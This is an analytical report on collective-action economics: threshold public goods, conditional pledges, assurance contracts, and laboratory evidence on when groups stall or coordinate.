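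In *The Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012) find that players can approach the efficient level of a public good without threatening to stop contributing. In every period, *n* players divide their resources between private consumption and a durable public good, such as a stock of infrastructure. There is no threshold. Players base their choices only on the current stock, so they cannot punish past behaviour. When players can withdraw what they have put in, the stock may settle at any of a range of levels, or cycle. When they cannot, and the good barely depreciates, the stock settles at the top of that range. A plausible reason is that nobody can respond to another's investment by withdrawing part of the stock, so players know their additions will last. As players become more patient, this highest level approaches the efficient one. According to Battaglini and Palfrey,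 a 2014 article by the same three economists shows that efficient outcomes are attainable without a threshold even when benefits are not linear.

Lockwood and Thomas, by contrast, find that a little reversibility allows more cooperation, because their players use it to punish. The threat of harsher punishment deters cheating more than the chance to backslide encourages it. In the model of Battaglini and colleagues, nobody punishes, so reversibility only adds the temptation to withdraw. Whether a pledge should be hard to undo therefore depends partly on whether the other members will respond to a breach.

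### Why these results do not rule out a stall

All of these models let members contribute in parts and assume that everyone knows everyone else's benefits and costs from the project. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, by contrast, each member's cost is private information, and a member joins completely or not at all.

If members know each other's costs, they can work out in advance whether a plan will succeed, so a shortfall can only mean that someone has broken the plan. The threat to stop contributing after a shortfall deters this, so members never have to carry it out. If costs are private, a member may instead fail to contribute because their cost exceeds what success is worth to them. If the others stop whenever a contribution is missing, they will sometimes abandon a project that enough of them would have completed. But if they carry on, a willing member can hold back and be mistaken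 for an unwilling one.

All-or-nothing joining removes Schelling's tether. A first mover risks her entire cost before she has seen any response.

Neither of the remaining factors, patience and favourable expectations, is enough to prevent stalling. Patience did not help the first mover in the three-member group with very short periods. Players in Marx and Matthews's game can hope to settle on one of the good equilibria, but every equilibrium that Battaglini and Palfrey study carries a risk of stalling when some members may be unwilling.

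Binary projects may not run smoothly even when everyone's willingness to contribute is known. *Collaboration Between and Within Groups* (Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar, 2022) models teams made up of several groups and finds inefficiently gradual progress, inaction, and cycles in which groups take turns moving the project forward.

Private costs alone do not explain the delay, however. In *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), Bulow and Klemperer study contests in which several firms must give up and each firm's value for a prize is private. Suppose ten firms are competing in a market that can support only seven, so three must leave, and a firm stops losing money once it leaves. Bulow and Klemperer find that the two firms with the lowest values leave immediately, and the remaining eight then wait to see which of them will be the third. A firm that expects to leave before the contest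 ends gains nothing by waiting and loses money every day it stays.

They also consider firms competing to set a technical standard, where every firm keeps losing until the industry settles on one, even firms that have abandoned their own proposals. Giving up brings no immediate relief, so firms hold out longer. How long a firm holds out does not depend on how many others must give up or on what they do. But firms still lose by holding out, and the contest ends.

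In a pledge drive, joining early costs money and waiting is free, whereas leaving the overcrowded market early saves money. Private costs cause a lasting stall only when people are free to wait in this way. All-or-nothing joining also does limited harm by itself. When all three members of the group are known to be willing, at most about one group in ten fails.

### How far a commitment can be divided

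Those who expect pledges to finish can reply that most real commitments can be split into smaller steps than the model allows. Countries can destroy weapons in batches, and trade negotiators already make concessions in rounds. A government can fund an agency for one year before committing to ten years.

Dividing each member's payment can help a great deal even when costs are private. In the three-member group with a benefit of 0.5, about 65 per cent of attempts fail. If all three members had already paid half of their costs, each would still owe between 0 and 0.5. A member deciding whether to continue compares the benefit only with what she still owes, so each would be willing to finish if the outcome depended on her. The failure rate would drop to about 10 per cent.

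But members also need a reason to pay the first half. Once a member with a total cost of 0.9 has paid half, she would gladly pay the remaining 0.45 to secure a benefit of 0.5. She can foresee this, so she will not pay the first half if it commits her to spending 0.9 in all.

Smaller first steps are easier to obtain, but they also carry less information. Suppose a member's total cost is 0.6 and the first step costs 0.06. She will never take the remaining steps, since they would cost 0.54 for a benefit of 0.5. Yet she gains by taking the first one if it raises by more than 12 percentage points the chance that the others will finish without her. The others cannot tell her from a member who intends to take every step. Experiments on gradual giving can show how people interpret such steps.

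The problem is worst when most of the cost lies in an indivisible final step, such as closing a profitable plant after years of committee meetings and published plans. Members may then have a long record of cooperation and still know almost nothing about who will take that step. They could demand a first step expensive enough to deter those who will not finish, but whoever went first would then risk losing more.

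## The view that early movers bring others along

Whoever commits first takes the largest risk, but her commitment can also change what others are willing to do. In the best-known model of this effect, from the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person joins once a given number of others have joined. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold. This report uses "personal threshold" to distinguish it from *m*, the number of participants the whole group needs.

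In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square where a riot may break out. Their personal thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average personal threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

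Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone in a group of *N* to join. For every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* people must have personal thresholds of *L* or less. The second crowd fails at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold that low. A sponsor could close this gap by persuading any other person to join unconditionally. Two people would then be rioting, which is enough for anyone with a threshold of 2, and the rest would follow as before. Macy and Evtushenko also describe a keener group, in which everyone has a personal threshold of 1. Nobody there starts, because nobody has a threshold of 0, but one recruit would bring in everybody.

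### How often one more person is enough

The sponsor in this example knows that there is only one gap and that one person can fill it. Granovetter also considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which personal thresholds are evenly spread. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, so about half end with at most one rioter. His assumptions also imply that the whole crowd riots in fewer than three cases in a hundred. If a sponsor recruits one person in a crowd without an instigator, there is still a 37 per cent chance that nobody follows.

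The spread of personal thresholds can matter more than their average. Granovetter takes 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve centered on 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, only around six people or fewer join. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone joins, because the wider spread supplies enough people who will join early. Widening the spread further lowers the final number, because more people have thresholds that the crowd never reaches.

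These results assume that people act only when enough others have joined to meet their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let people act early or late by mistake, and find that a little randomness can restart a stalled process. Huberman and Glance, in *Diversity and Collective Action*, likewise find long standstills that end in sudden cooperation, and these end sooner when people hold different beliefs. But people in both models can change their minds, and the mistakes are not always rare. At the lower of Macy and Evtushenko's two main noise levels, someone who wants a tenth of the group to join first has a 12 per cent chance of joining in any round when nobody else has joined. A government is unlikely to ratify a treaty by mistake nearly that often.

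### What a sponsor can do when joining is costly

Granovetter's rioters respond to the size of the crowd because a larger crowd makes arrest less likely. In a threshold public good, a member's cost stays the same as others join, but the chance that contributing will achieve anything changes. Granovetter's description still fits the three-member group with a benefit of 0.5. When periods are very short, members with a cost below 0.211 have a personal threshold of zero, those with a cost between 0.211 and 0.5 have a threshold of one, and those with a higher cost never join. The group with costs of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.7, which never gets started, is a small version of Macy and Evtushenko's keen crowd.

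A sponsor could start that group by offering a little over 0.06 to whoever commits first. But if she made the same offer to every such group, the success rate would rise only from 35 to 39 per cent, because the offer does nothing to ensure that anyone will follow. She would do much better to supply one of the two commitments herself, since one willing member would then be enough and 87.5 per cent of groups would succeed.

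Fundraisers call a large early gift seed money. Andreoni's *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising* (1998) explains its effect by assuming that charities have fixed costs, so that a small total buys nothing. Suppose a roof repair costs 100 and is worth 15 to each of ten residents. No resident will pay 100 alone, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to give. If a donor gives 90, any one resident would rather pay the remaining 10 than go without the repair. The residents may still wait for one another to pay, but it is no longer an equilibrium for all of them to refuse.

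List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this idea by asking 3,000 households to support a university campaign. Raising the announced seed money from 10 to 67 per cent of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold. This is good evidence that seed money attracts gifts, but it does not show why. A large seed gift leaves less to raise, but it may also persuade donors that somebody has examined the project and approves of it.

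### Leading by example

In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) examines this second explanation, asking how a leader can persuade rational followers when she has reasons to mislead them. A team leader who knows what a project is worth can always claim that it is promising. Working hard on it where others can see is more convincing, because she would be wasting her effort if the project were worthless.

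Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) studied this idea in a two-player laboratory game in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*. Each player either keeps 40 pence or contributes it. A contribution pays each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and in the main version only the leader knows the amount. A follower who cannot see the leader's choice expects an average return of 30 pence, so he keeps his 40. If he sees her contribute, he can rule out a return of 0, because she would have lost her 40 pence. The remaining possibilities average 45, so he contributes too. Because the leader can foresee this, she contributes even when the return is only 30, and each player ends up with 60 pence instead of 40.

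The students played much as the theory predicts. Followers copied a contribution 81 per cent of the time, and total contributions were 50 per cent higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. But when both players knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice did not significantly change the total. At a known return of 30, followers matched only a third of the leaders' contributions. Potters and colleagues conclude that leaders succeed mainly by conveying information.

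Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, found instead that leading by example works more through reciprocity, with followers responding to a leader's effort by making an effort themselves. Potters and colleagues suggest that reciprocity had more scope in that experiment because play was repeated, whereas their own experiment kept changing the pairs. Governments that negotiate with one another for decades are closer to the repeated game, so an early mover among them might attract followers even if it has no information that they lack.

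### Firms that wait for one another

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, study firms choosing between an old technical standard and a new one, where each firm benefits from using the same standard as the others. Suppose the firms decide in turn, and everyone knows that every firm would gain if they all switched. The last firm will switch if the others have. The firm before it can count on this, so it will switch if those before it have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, so they all switch. Farrell and Saloner show that this reasoning can fail when firms are unsure of one another's preferences.

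In an example with invented figures, two firms have two chances to adopt a new standard. Each knows only its own gain from adopting, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and both lose 4 if they end up on different standards. If one firm switches at the first chance, the other follows unless it dislikes the new standard by more than 4, which gives a 70 per cent chance that it follows. A firm with a gain of 2 therefore expects 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8 from going first. If it waits, there is a 40 per cent chance that the other firm goes first and it gets 2, so waiting is also worth 0.8. Only firms with gains above 2 go first. If each firm would gain 1, both stay with the old standard, although either would follow if the other switched.

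This happens to only one in 25 of the pairs in which both firms would gain. By contrast, three in ten of the three-member groups that could succeed never start. One reason is that a firm left behind on the old standard loses by it, so it will follow even if it mildly dislikes the new one, whereas someone who stays out of a threshold public good still shares the benefit. The spread of a new technology is therefore weak evidence that a pledge will spread similarly.

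### How an early move can backfire

When one member commits early, the others can benefit more without contributing. Potters and colleagues point out that Hermalin's model leaves this out, because one person's contribution does not reduce the need for another's. If it did, they say, contributing in sequence would often lower the total. In a threshold public good, if everybody knows that one member is keen, the others may leave the cost to her.

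When few people respond to the first move, members also learn that others may be unwilling to contribute. *Leadership without Leaders?* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 8,000 electronic petitions to the British government. About 95 per cent failed to collect the 500 signatures needed for an official reply, and the number of signatures on the first day was among the best predictors of success. Early signatures may have attracted later ones, but a popular cause would also collect more signatures both on its first day and later. In the paper's public goods experiments, extraverts were more willing to start, and rounds without a minimum level of extraversion among the players seldom reached their funding target. This gives some support to the idea that groups need starters.

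A failed attempt can also discourage another. Gieczewski and Kocak (2023), in *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles*, discuss earlier models in which citizens try to overthrow a regime of fixed but unknown strength. If the regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it was strong enough to withstand it, and in one equilibrium nobody attacks again.

In Gieczewski and Kocak's model, the prospect of a second chance can prevent the first attempt. In their simplest example, two citizens have two opportunities to protest, and the regime falls only if both protest on the same occasion. Suppose protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 1, the fall of the regime raises it by about 3, and a benefit one period away counts for 0.8 of its value. Each citizen sees the value of success with a slight error, so neither can be quite sure what the other will do.

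A citizen who thinks the other citizen is as likely to protest as to stay at home will protest at the last opportunity, because a 50% chance of 3 at a cost of 1 gives her an expected gain of 0.5. At the first opportunity, she knows that they will probably succeed next time, when each will net 2, worth 1.6 today. Protesting now gives her a 50% chance of 3 and a 50% chance of 1.6, minus the cost of 1, for an expected gain of 1.3. This is less than 1.6, so she waits, and so does the other citizen. With only one opportunity, they would have protested at once and netted 2 each, so the second opportunity leaves both worse off.

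With many citizens and opportunities to protest, this reasoning often produces waves of protest separated by quiet periods. *Collective procrastination and protest cycles* (2025), the published version, describes potential protests as crowding one another out. The result does not apply directly to a pledge, because a sunk commitment still counts at the next meeting, while a lone protester achieves nothing that lasts until the next protest. It applies better to the launch of a pledge, since governments have less reason to start at this summit if they expect next year's to be just as good an occasion. Long gaps between chances to join make a stall more likely, so a campaign should offer many such chances once it has begun but few chances to restart.

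### What separates a bandwagon from a stall

A bandwagon can start only if some members have costs low enough to move first. Suppose costs in the three-member group ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 instead of from 0 to 1. The average cost would still be 0.5, and half of all members would still have costs below the benefit. But a first mover would have at most a 75 per cent chance of finding a follower, so her expected benefit would be at most 0.375, which is less than the lowest possible cost. When periods are very short, no such group would ever start, whereas 35 per cent of groups with costs from 0 to 1 succeed.

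Who starts matters because people give some people's actions more weight than others'. Granovetter imagines someone who will riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. Only 48 have, but he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he counts each friend twice. To him the rioters seem to make up 52.5 per cent of the crowd, so he joins. Such ties can also discourage joining, because friends who hold back get more weight too. In simulations of the crowd that would otherwise riot in full, adding friendships most often left a single rioter.

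A first move is also informative only if the leader gives up enough by making it. If the leader in Potters and colleagues' game could contribute for free, she might do so even when the return was 0, and the follower would learn nothing. Similarly, if everybody knows that a sponsor paid a recruit to join, her joining reduces the number still missing but gives no evidence that the goal is worthwhile. Rivals would likewise learn little from an AI company's unilateral commitment if the company had planned to take the same step anyway.

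## The view that conditional pledges remove the risk

A first mover can lose her payment only because she pays before she knows whether anyone will follow. The obvious remedy is for members to sign first and for nobody to pay until enough have signed. All-or-nothing crowdfunding works this way, and economists call the arrangement an assurance contract.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town facing a flood. A dike six feet high will save the town, and anything lower is useless. A resident who works on it while the others stay at home loses 100. If the others build it, she gets 900 when she helps and 950 when she doesn't. The mayor then announces that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Nobody now wastes effort on a dike that will be too low, so the loss of 100 becomes zero. But 950 is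 still more than 900, so a selfish resident who expects the others to come will still free ride by staying at home.

### Refunds that make everyone pivotal

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, found a case in which refunds prevent free riding as well. Residents of a street may each offer any sum towards a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its price and otherwise returns the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the light costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of three residents, who offer 40, 30 and 30. The offers add up to exactly the price, so if any resident offered less, the collector would not buy the light, and that resident would lose a light worth 60 to save at most 40.

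Everyone offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since no resident would pay 100 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude such outcomes with two requirements: each resident's plan must still make sense if the others occasionally make mistakes, and no other plan may match or beat it in every case. A failed offer costs nothing, so even a tiny chance that the others fall just short is a reason to offer something. Under these requirements, every equilibrium outcome is efficient, and the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in the core, where no subgroup could do better for itself with its own money.

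The result depends on residents knowing one another's valuations. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that otherwise each resident may offer less, accepting a lower chance of getting the light in order to save money. They add that a little uncertainty does little harm when there is only one light to buy. The result also depends on residents being able to offer any sum, so that the offers can match the price exactly. If each member instead has a fixed private cost, as in the groups considered so far, too many may sign, and the surplus signatories then bear that cost for something they would have had anyway.

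### The three-member group with conditional pledges

The group of three, with a threshold of two, a benefit of 0.5 and costs uniform between 0 and 1, shows how much conditional pledges achieve when costs are private. The figures below were calculated for this report from the model's assumptions.

Suppose first that members can sign only once, all at the same moment, and that every signatory pays if two or more have signed. If neither of the others signs, a member's signature has no effect. If exactly one other signs, it gains her *v* − *c*. If both others sign, it loses her *c*, because the group would have succeeded without her. When members sign at costs up to a cutoff *c*, exactly one of the other two signs with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), and both sign with probability *c*². The member at the cutoff is therefore indifferent when

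2*c*(1 − *c*)(0.5 − *c*) = *c*² × *c*.

Dividing by *c* and collecting terms gives *c*² − 3*c* + 1 = 0, whose only solution below 1 is about 0.382. No member ever pays alone, and at least two members have costs below this value in 32.6 per cent of groups.

Half of all groups contain two members with costs below 0.5, so about 17 in every hundred groups still fail needlessly. Free riding causes all of these failures. If a member who stayed out received nothing, everyone with a cost below 0.5 would sign, and every group that could succeed would do so at once.

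Now suppose that the list stays open until two have signed. With sunk commitments, first moves stopped once the lowest remaining cost *l* reached 0.211, because the value *Q*(*l*) of having moved first no longer covered the cost of moving. A conditional signatory pays only when success arrives, so she discounts her cost by as much as her benefit. Having signed first is then worth

*Q*(*l*) × (*v* − *l*)/*v*,

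which is positive whenever *l* is below *v*. At a cost of 0.3, for example, moving first used to mean an expected loss of 0.141. Signing first now brings an expected gain of 0.064. No member with a cost below 0.5 will let the list die, since her signature costs her nothing unless somebody follows and may bring her a net benefit. All the groups that can succeed therefore eventually do.

The same reasoning covers higher thresholds. When one signature is missing, a willing member eventually supplies it. Signing when two are missing therefore has some value, and the signer owes nothing unless the list fills up. The argument repeats for each earlier signature, back to the first.

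| Rule | Groups that succeed | Groups in which one member pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk commitments, one decision | 0% | 0% |
| Sunk commitments, unlimited time | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| Conditional pledges, one decision | 32.6% | 0% |
| Conditional pledges, list stays open | 50% | 0% |

Members still wait, however, in the hope that two others will sign without them. When periods are very short, the cutoff rises, both before and after the first signature, as slowly as it did when one volunteer was missing. To see why, consider the member at the cutoff before anybody has signed. She nets *v* − *c* as soon as another member signs, whether she signs now or waits, because if she waits she can sign immediately after the other member. She is therefore indifferent only if others come forward at the same speed in both cases.

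The group with costs of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.7 never started under sunk commitments. With conditional pledges and a discount rate of 5 per cent a month, it collects its first signature after about ten weeks and its second after four months. Half of the successful groups finish within five and a half months, but one in ten takes more than two years. On average, the delay reduces the present value of the benefit by about a third, whatever the discount rate.

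This makes a single signing day a better option than its success rate suggests. With an open list, 50% more groups succeed, but the members lose most of that advantage by waiting for one another. After accounting for delay and everything the members pay, an average group gains a total of 0.375 from an open list and 0.354 from a single signing day.

### Paying people who sign when the target is missed

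With a single signing day, nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a lone signature achieves nothing. Requiring unanimity does not solve this. If Tabarrok's mayor announces that the town will build the dike only if every resident agrees to help, a resident who expects one refusal still has no reason to agree. With 25 residents, the game has more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If agreeing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, the only equilibria left are the one where everybody agrees and the one where nobody does.

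Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the contract fails. An entrepreneur offers the contract to *N* people. If fewer than *K* accept, she pays each person who accepted a bonus, *F*. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays her *S*, and she produces the good. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the good is worth $100 to each person, *S* is $80, and the contract succeeds only if everyone signs. A person who signs receives the bonus if anyone else refuses, and gains $20 if everyone else signs. A person who refuses gets nothing in either case. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do, so everyone signs and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

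Signing is the best choice regardless of what others do only if the contract needs everyone to sign. If it needs only *K* people, fewer than the whole group, a person who expects enough others to sign prefers to stay out. In Tabarrok's pure-strategy equilibria, exactly *K* people sign, so the contract still succeeds, but the model does not determine which people pay.

The contract is weaker still when members' valuations are private. In the three-member group with a single signing day, a bonus of 0.1 for a lone signatory raises the cutoff from 0.382 to 0.419 and the success rate from 32.6 to 37.9 per cent. It also rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, since anyone who expected that would sign to collect the bonus. But a sponsor would have to pay the bonus in about 42 per cent of attempts.

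Tabarrok's entrepreneur earns the money from successful contracts, and he calculates her expected profit when valuations are private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Her most profitable contract fails half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. His formula multiplies the number of signatures required by the chance that exactly that many people sign. Because this chance shrinks as the group grows, profit rises more slowly than the number of people, although Tabarrok describes the two as proportional. With 101 people, the formula gives a profit of about 2 on a good worth about 50 to them in total. With 10,001 people, it gives about 20 on a good worth about 5,000. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some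 floor.

Tabarrok remains confident, reporting in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in the laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But a compact among governments or companies has no sales revenue to fund a bonus, so it would need an outside sponsor willing to pay the bonuses if the compact failed.

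### Letting each member name her own number

An organiser who sets the threshold has to guess how many people are willing to contribute. *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015) describes a mechanism that lets the members set it themselves. Each member names a number *k*, which means "I will contribute if at least *k* people do, counting me". The organiser then finds the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. A member can refuse to contribute by naming a number larger than the total number of members.

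In one of Reischmann's examples, each of five people has one unit of money, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them. Three people pledge their unit on the condition that total contributions reach 3, and the other two refuse. The three contributors end up with 1.2 each, more than the 1.0 they would have if nobody contributed, while the two who refused have 2.2 each. Nobody would gain by changing their own choice. If a contributor withdrew, the total would fall below 3, the other two contributors would keep their money, and she would be back at 1.0. A refuser who joined would drop from 2.2 to 1.6.

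This outcome is also Pareto efficient, which means no change could help one person without hurting another. The mechanism can therefore work as intended and protect those who contribute, while still leaving two people in five free riding.

If the five play only once, all of them refusing is equally stable. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) get a better prediction in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* by assuming that people play repeatedly and avoid messages that others could exploit. Suppose four of the five contribute, which gives each of them 1.6. If a contributor has named 3, another may drop out and leave her paying for a total worth only 1.2 to her. If she names 4, she pays the same today, but nobody can drop out at her expense. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that when people adjust their messages this way from round to round,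 all stable outcomes are Pareto efficient.

Later versions apply the idea to contributions of varying size. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) has members make two statements of the form "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*". In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, which he marks as very preliminary, Oechssler (2026) explains why one statement may not be enough. A government with only one must risk the present arrangement whenever it proposes a more ambitious one, so the group can get stuck at a modest level. With two, it can use the first to keep what the group has and the second to offer more if the others do too.

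All these results rely on repetition. A group that decides every year how much to pay into a fund can reach a good outcome by adjusting its offers, but a company deciding whether to close a plant permanently has no later round in which to adjust.

### Vetoes and broken promises

Requiring every member to sign would remove the free riding that remains, but it would also let one unwilling member block the rest. In the three-member group, where two contributions are enough, requiring all three signatures makes every member pivotal, so everyone with a cost below 0.5 signs without delay. But the success rate drops from 50 to 12.5 per cent. In the community event of the opening example, where three volunteers out of ten are enough, an open list would eventually succeed about 95 per cent of the time. If all ten had to sign, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

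A high threshold is also hard to stick to. Suppose two of the three have signed and the third refuses. The two would both gain by dropping the requirement and going ahead, and if the third foresees this, she has less reason to sign. She may also use her veto to ask for concessions.

The pledge must also bind once enough members have signed. If the group has exactly as many signatories as it needs, each is pivotal and has a reason to keep her word, but only if she trusts the others to keep theirs, and the contract was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. If signatories keep their promises only nine times in ten, one member of a pair will contribute alone in 18 per cent of cases, and members with costs between 0.45 and 0.5 will no longer sign. A third signatory would provide a margin of safety, but each of the three could then break her promise in the hope that the other two would be enough.

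Tabarrok assumes that someone can enforce the contract, just as someone makes lotteries pay out their prizes. Oechssler suggests national laws, refundable deposits and contracts that software carries out automatically as ways to bind members where no central authority exists. Each of these holds a member to her own pledge, but someone must still determine whether the others have met her condition. That is easy when members deposit money and much harder when they promise conduct that outsiders can barely observe.

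Conditional signatures are weaker evidence of willingness than sunk commitments. A member with a cost of 0.7 would lose 0.2 if the list filled up, but if she is sure it never will, she can sign for the sake of appearances. A long list that is still far from its threshold may include many such members.

Signing may also be a burden in itself, because a government uses up political capital and a company has to consult its lawyers and investors. Suppose each signatory in the three-member group loses 0.05, a tenth of the benefit, whether or not the list fills up. The stall then returns in a weaker form. No one signs first once the lowest remaining cost reaches about 0.30, and the success rate of the open list falls from 50 to about 38 per cent.

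### When the pledge is a name

Sometimes the main risk of joining is that others learn who has joined. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) considers employees who object to a policy but fear retaliation. Under a social assurance contract, they sign a letter in private, and an administrator publishes all the names together once there are enough for the signatories to protect one another. If there are never enough, nobody learns who signed.

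In Cashman's example, one employee has already signed a public letter, and four others agree with it. One of the four will sign if her name brings the total to at least two, another if hers brings it to three, and the last two only if theirs would be among five names. In public, the letter stalls at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth to sign. Both would be safe if their names appeared together, but agreeing to sign at noon does not ensure this, because one might sign and the other might not. An administrator who already holds both signatures can publish them together, taking the total from three to five.

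The argument assumes that additional names never make existing signatories less safe, that any person acting alone may fail to follow through, and that employers punish public signatures but cannot discover private ones. Under these assumptions, Cashman proves that a group can get past such a barrier while guaranteeing everyone protection only if somebody holds private commitments before publishing them. If signing is also free and the administrator is trustworthy, a person does at least as well by signing as by abstaining, whatever the others do. Her name appears only alongside names that make speaking worthwhile for her, so she gains nothing by waiting to see who goes first.

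This conclusion is weaker if signing takes even a little effort. If two people are safe only together, each will then abstain if she expects the other to. In the companion paper *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), Cashman examines this case with people who are unsure how favourable conditions are. In his numerical example, they speak openly once conditions reach 0.643 on the model's scale, and sign the contract once conditions reach 0.618. The gain is modest and requires a credible core of people who will take part regardless. A refund also cannot protect signatories if the contract is a trap for collecting names, if the list leaks, or if people who signed in bad faith disown the letter as soon as it appears. Cashman therefore calls for an independent administrator or a cryptographic protocol, and for extra signatures to offset those who recant.

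Cashman's payoffs in the first paper rule out free riding, because a supporter whose name does not appear receives zero even if the letter succeeds. This is reasonable if what people value is speaking out under their own names. But if the letter persuades the employer to drop the policy, those who never signed benefit as well, and each supporter again has a reason to leave the signing to others. For the three-member group with a single signing day, the success rate would be 50 per cent if outsiders received nothing, but it is 32.6 per cent when they share the benefit. The companion paper likewise requires that people become keener to join as others do, but Cashman cites the Hong Kong protest experiment as evidence that this is not always so.

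## What laboratory experiments show

In a laboratory, experimenters set the costs, the benefit and the threshold, so they know which groups could have succeeded and can trace where groups went wrong. Nobody can do this for a treaty whose parties keep their costs private. But experimenters usually also tell every player what contributing costs the others. Players then don't have to wonder whether a silent player is unwilling or waiting, and that doubt causes most of the failures in the three-member group from the earlier sections.

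### Seeing who has committed

Choi, Gale and colleagues (2008), in *Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination*, ran a game very similar to that one. Each of three students had a token worth 50 cents and three chances to contribute it. If at least two contributed, all three received a dollar. Nobody could take a contribution back. Everyone knew the rules, so each student knew that the others would gain by supplying the last token needed. Choi and colleagues varied only who could see whose contributions. Each student played 25 games, with new partners drawn at random each time.

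| What the students could see | Games | Nobody pays | One pays alone | At least two pay (success) | All three pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 9.2% | 39.0% | 51.8% | 11.4% |
| Two students see each other | 550 | 9.8% | 31.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| Two students see the third | 550 | 8.7% | 27.6% | 63.6% | 17.5% |
| A chain: one sees the second, who sees the third | 600 | 8.7% | 21.5% | 69.8% | 12.8% |
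| Everyone sees everyone | 275 | 7.6% | 22.5% | 69.8% | 19.3% |
| One student sees the other two | 575 | 14.6% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Students who couldn't see each other's contributions were in effect making one simultaneous decision. Their behavior was very close to an equilibrium of that game in which each student contributes with probability one half and half of all groups succeed. When everyone could see all contributions, the success rate rose by 18 percentage points and far fewer students contributed alone. The comparison is a little rough because the full-visibility data come from a single session of 33 Berkeley students. The same students also played repeatedly, so the 275 games provide much less information than 275 separate groups would.

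Groups did best when one student could see the other two students' contributions and those two could see no one's. The observer could wait until the last period and contribute only if the group still needed exactly one token. As a result, few students contributed to groups that fell short, and few gave tokens their group didn't need. When all three students could see each other's contributions, they all had the same reason to wait.

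Students often contributed first when someone else could see their choices but they could see no one else's. In three of the arrangements, 57 to 66 per cent of these students contributed in the first period. In the chain, the student in the middle contributed in the second period 54 per cent of the time after seeing a commitment and 12 per cent of the time after seeing none. This is good evidence that early commitments can lead others to contribute. It also points to a different explanation from that of Potters and colleagues, who found that leaders succeeded mainly by conveying information. Here everyone already knew what the good was worth, and the first commitment mattered because only one more was then needed.

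### Who supplies the last contribution

In the games with full visibility, 150 of the 275 groups entered the last period with exactly one commitment. Each of the two remaining students could then net one token by paying. Holding out would bring two tokens if the other student paid and nothing otherwise, so a student who expected the other to pay half the time would be indifferent. Neither had a reason to pay before the last period, since the other might do it first. The students behaved largely as this predicts, with 13 per cent of those who had seen one commitment contributing in the second period and 47 per cent in the third. Choi and colleagues' figures imply that both held out in about 45 of the 150 groups, so the first mover had paid for nothing, and that both paid in about 35, when one payment would have been enough.

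By contrast, a student who watched the other two supplied the missing token 89 per cent of the time when exactly one of them had contributed by the last period, because she could hardly expect anyone else to do it. When two students could each supply the missing token, at least one did so in only about 70 per cent of groups. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, a larger pool of volunteers makes success more likely when one commitment is missing, because the extra person may be the only willing one. In the experiment, the students all knew that the others stood to gain, so a second volunteer mainly gave the first an excuse not to contribute.

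In more than half of the 83 failures with full visibility, the group was one commitment short when the deadline arrived. These failures are due to free riding rather than stalling, since the group would eventually have finished with unlimited time.

The rest look more like stalls. In 44 groups nobody had contributed before the last period, and at most six of these groups succeeded. Students in the 44 groups contributed only 22 per cent of the time in the last period, whereas 51 per cent of the students who could not see what others did contributed at some point. The pattern was similar in groups with one watcher. When neither of the students she could see had contributed by the end of the second period, only four of the 118 groups succeeded.

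Students were evidently discouraged when others held back, as Battaglini and Palfrey expect, although this taught them nothing about the cost of a token. They may have learned something about each other instead. A student who has passed up two chances is probably less inclined to contribute than the average, and this hidden reluctance works like a private cost that the experimenters did not set. Or each student may have come to expect the others to stay out, which makes staying out the best reply. The results fit both explanations.

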